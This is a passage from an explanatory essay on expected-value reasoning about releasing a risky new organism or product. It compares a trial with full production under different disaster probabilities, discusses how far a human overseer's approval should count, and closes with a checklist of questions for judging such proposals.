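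With a ten-year delay, the company should keep to the fallback if the benefit is below about $0.14 billion a year and run a trial if it is between that figure and $1.58 billion. Above $1.58 billion, it should go straight to full production, because each year of waiting would cost more than the expected damage it prevents.

Many people would reject that last recommendation, because it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of $20 trillion in damage. The formulas treat that chance as equivalent to a certain loss of $20 billion. Taleb and colleagues would not make that comparison if the damage counted as ruin. A regulator could instead set a maximum acceptable risk before looking at the benefits, as Kent recommends for physics experiments.

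The danger prior matters at least as much as the two inputs in the table. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the benefit would have to exceed $15.8 billion a year to justify skipping the trial. At 0.01%, it would have to exceed only $0.16 billion. Nobody can measure this probability, so the company can get the answer it wants by arguing about its value.

An overseer's approval can have the same effect. Suppose the company believes she would catch half of all disastrous proposals while rejecting 10% of harmless ones. Her approval then lowers the risk to about 0.056%, and full production becomes the better choice even with a benefit of $1 billion a year. Skipping the trial would be a mistake if she couldn't tell disastrous proposals from harmless ones, so the company needs evidence of her judgement before it treats her approval as a reason to move faster.

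### Questions for judging a proposal

The same questions apply to a new organism, material or machine:

1. Which harms did the tests look for, and are they only the harms of whatever it replaces?
2. What will exist afterwards that has never existed before, including anything it turns into?
3. Which dangers does theory limit, and what would the theory have to leave out for the limit to be wrong?
4. How likely is a disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and who chose that figure?
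5. Does the stated benefit compare the proposal with the best available fallback?
6. What does the overseer know that the proposer doesn't?
7. How long could harm take to appear, and how much will people have released by then?
8. Who will look for harm, and which result would stop the next step?
9. If everyone stopped using it tomorrow, how long would the damage continue?
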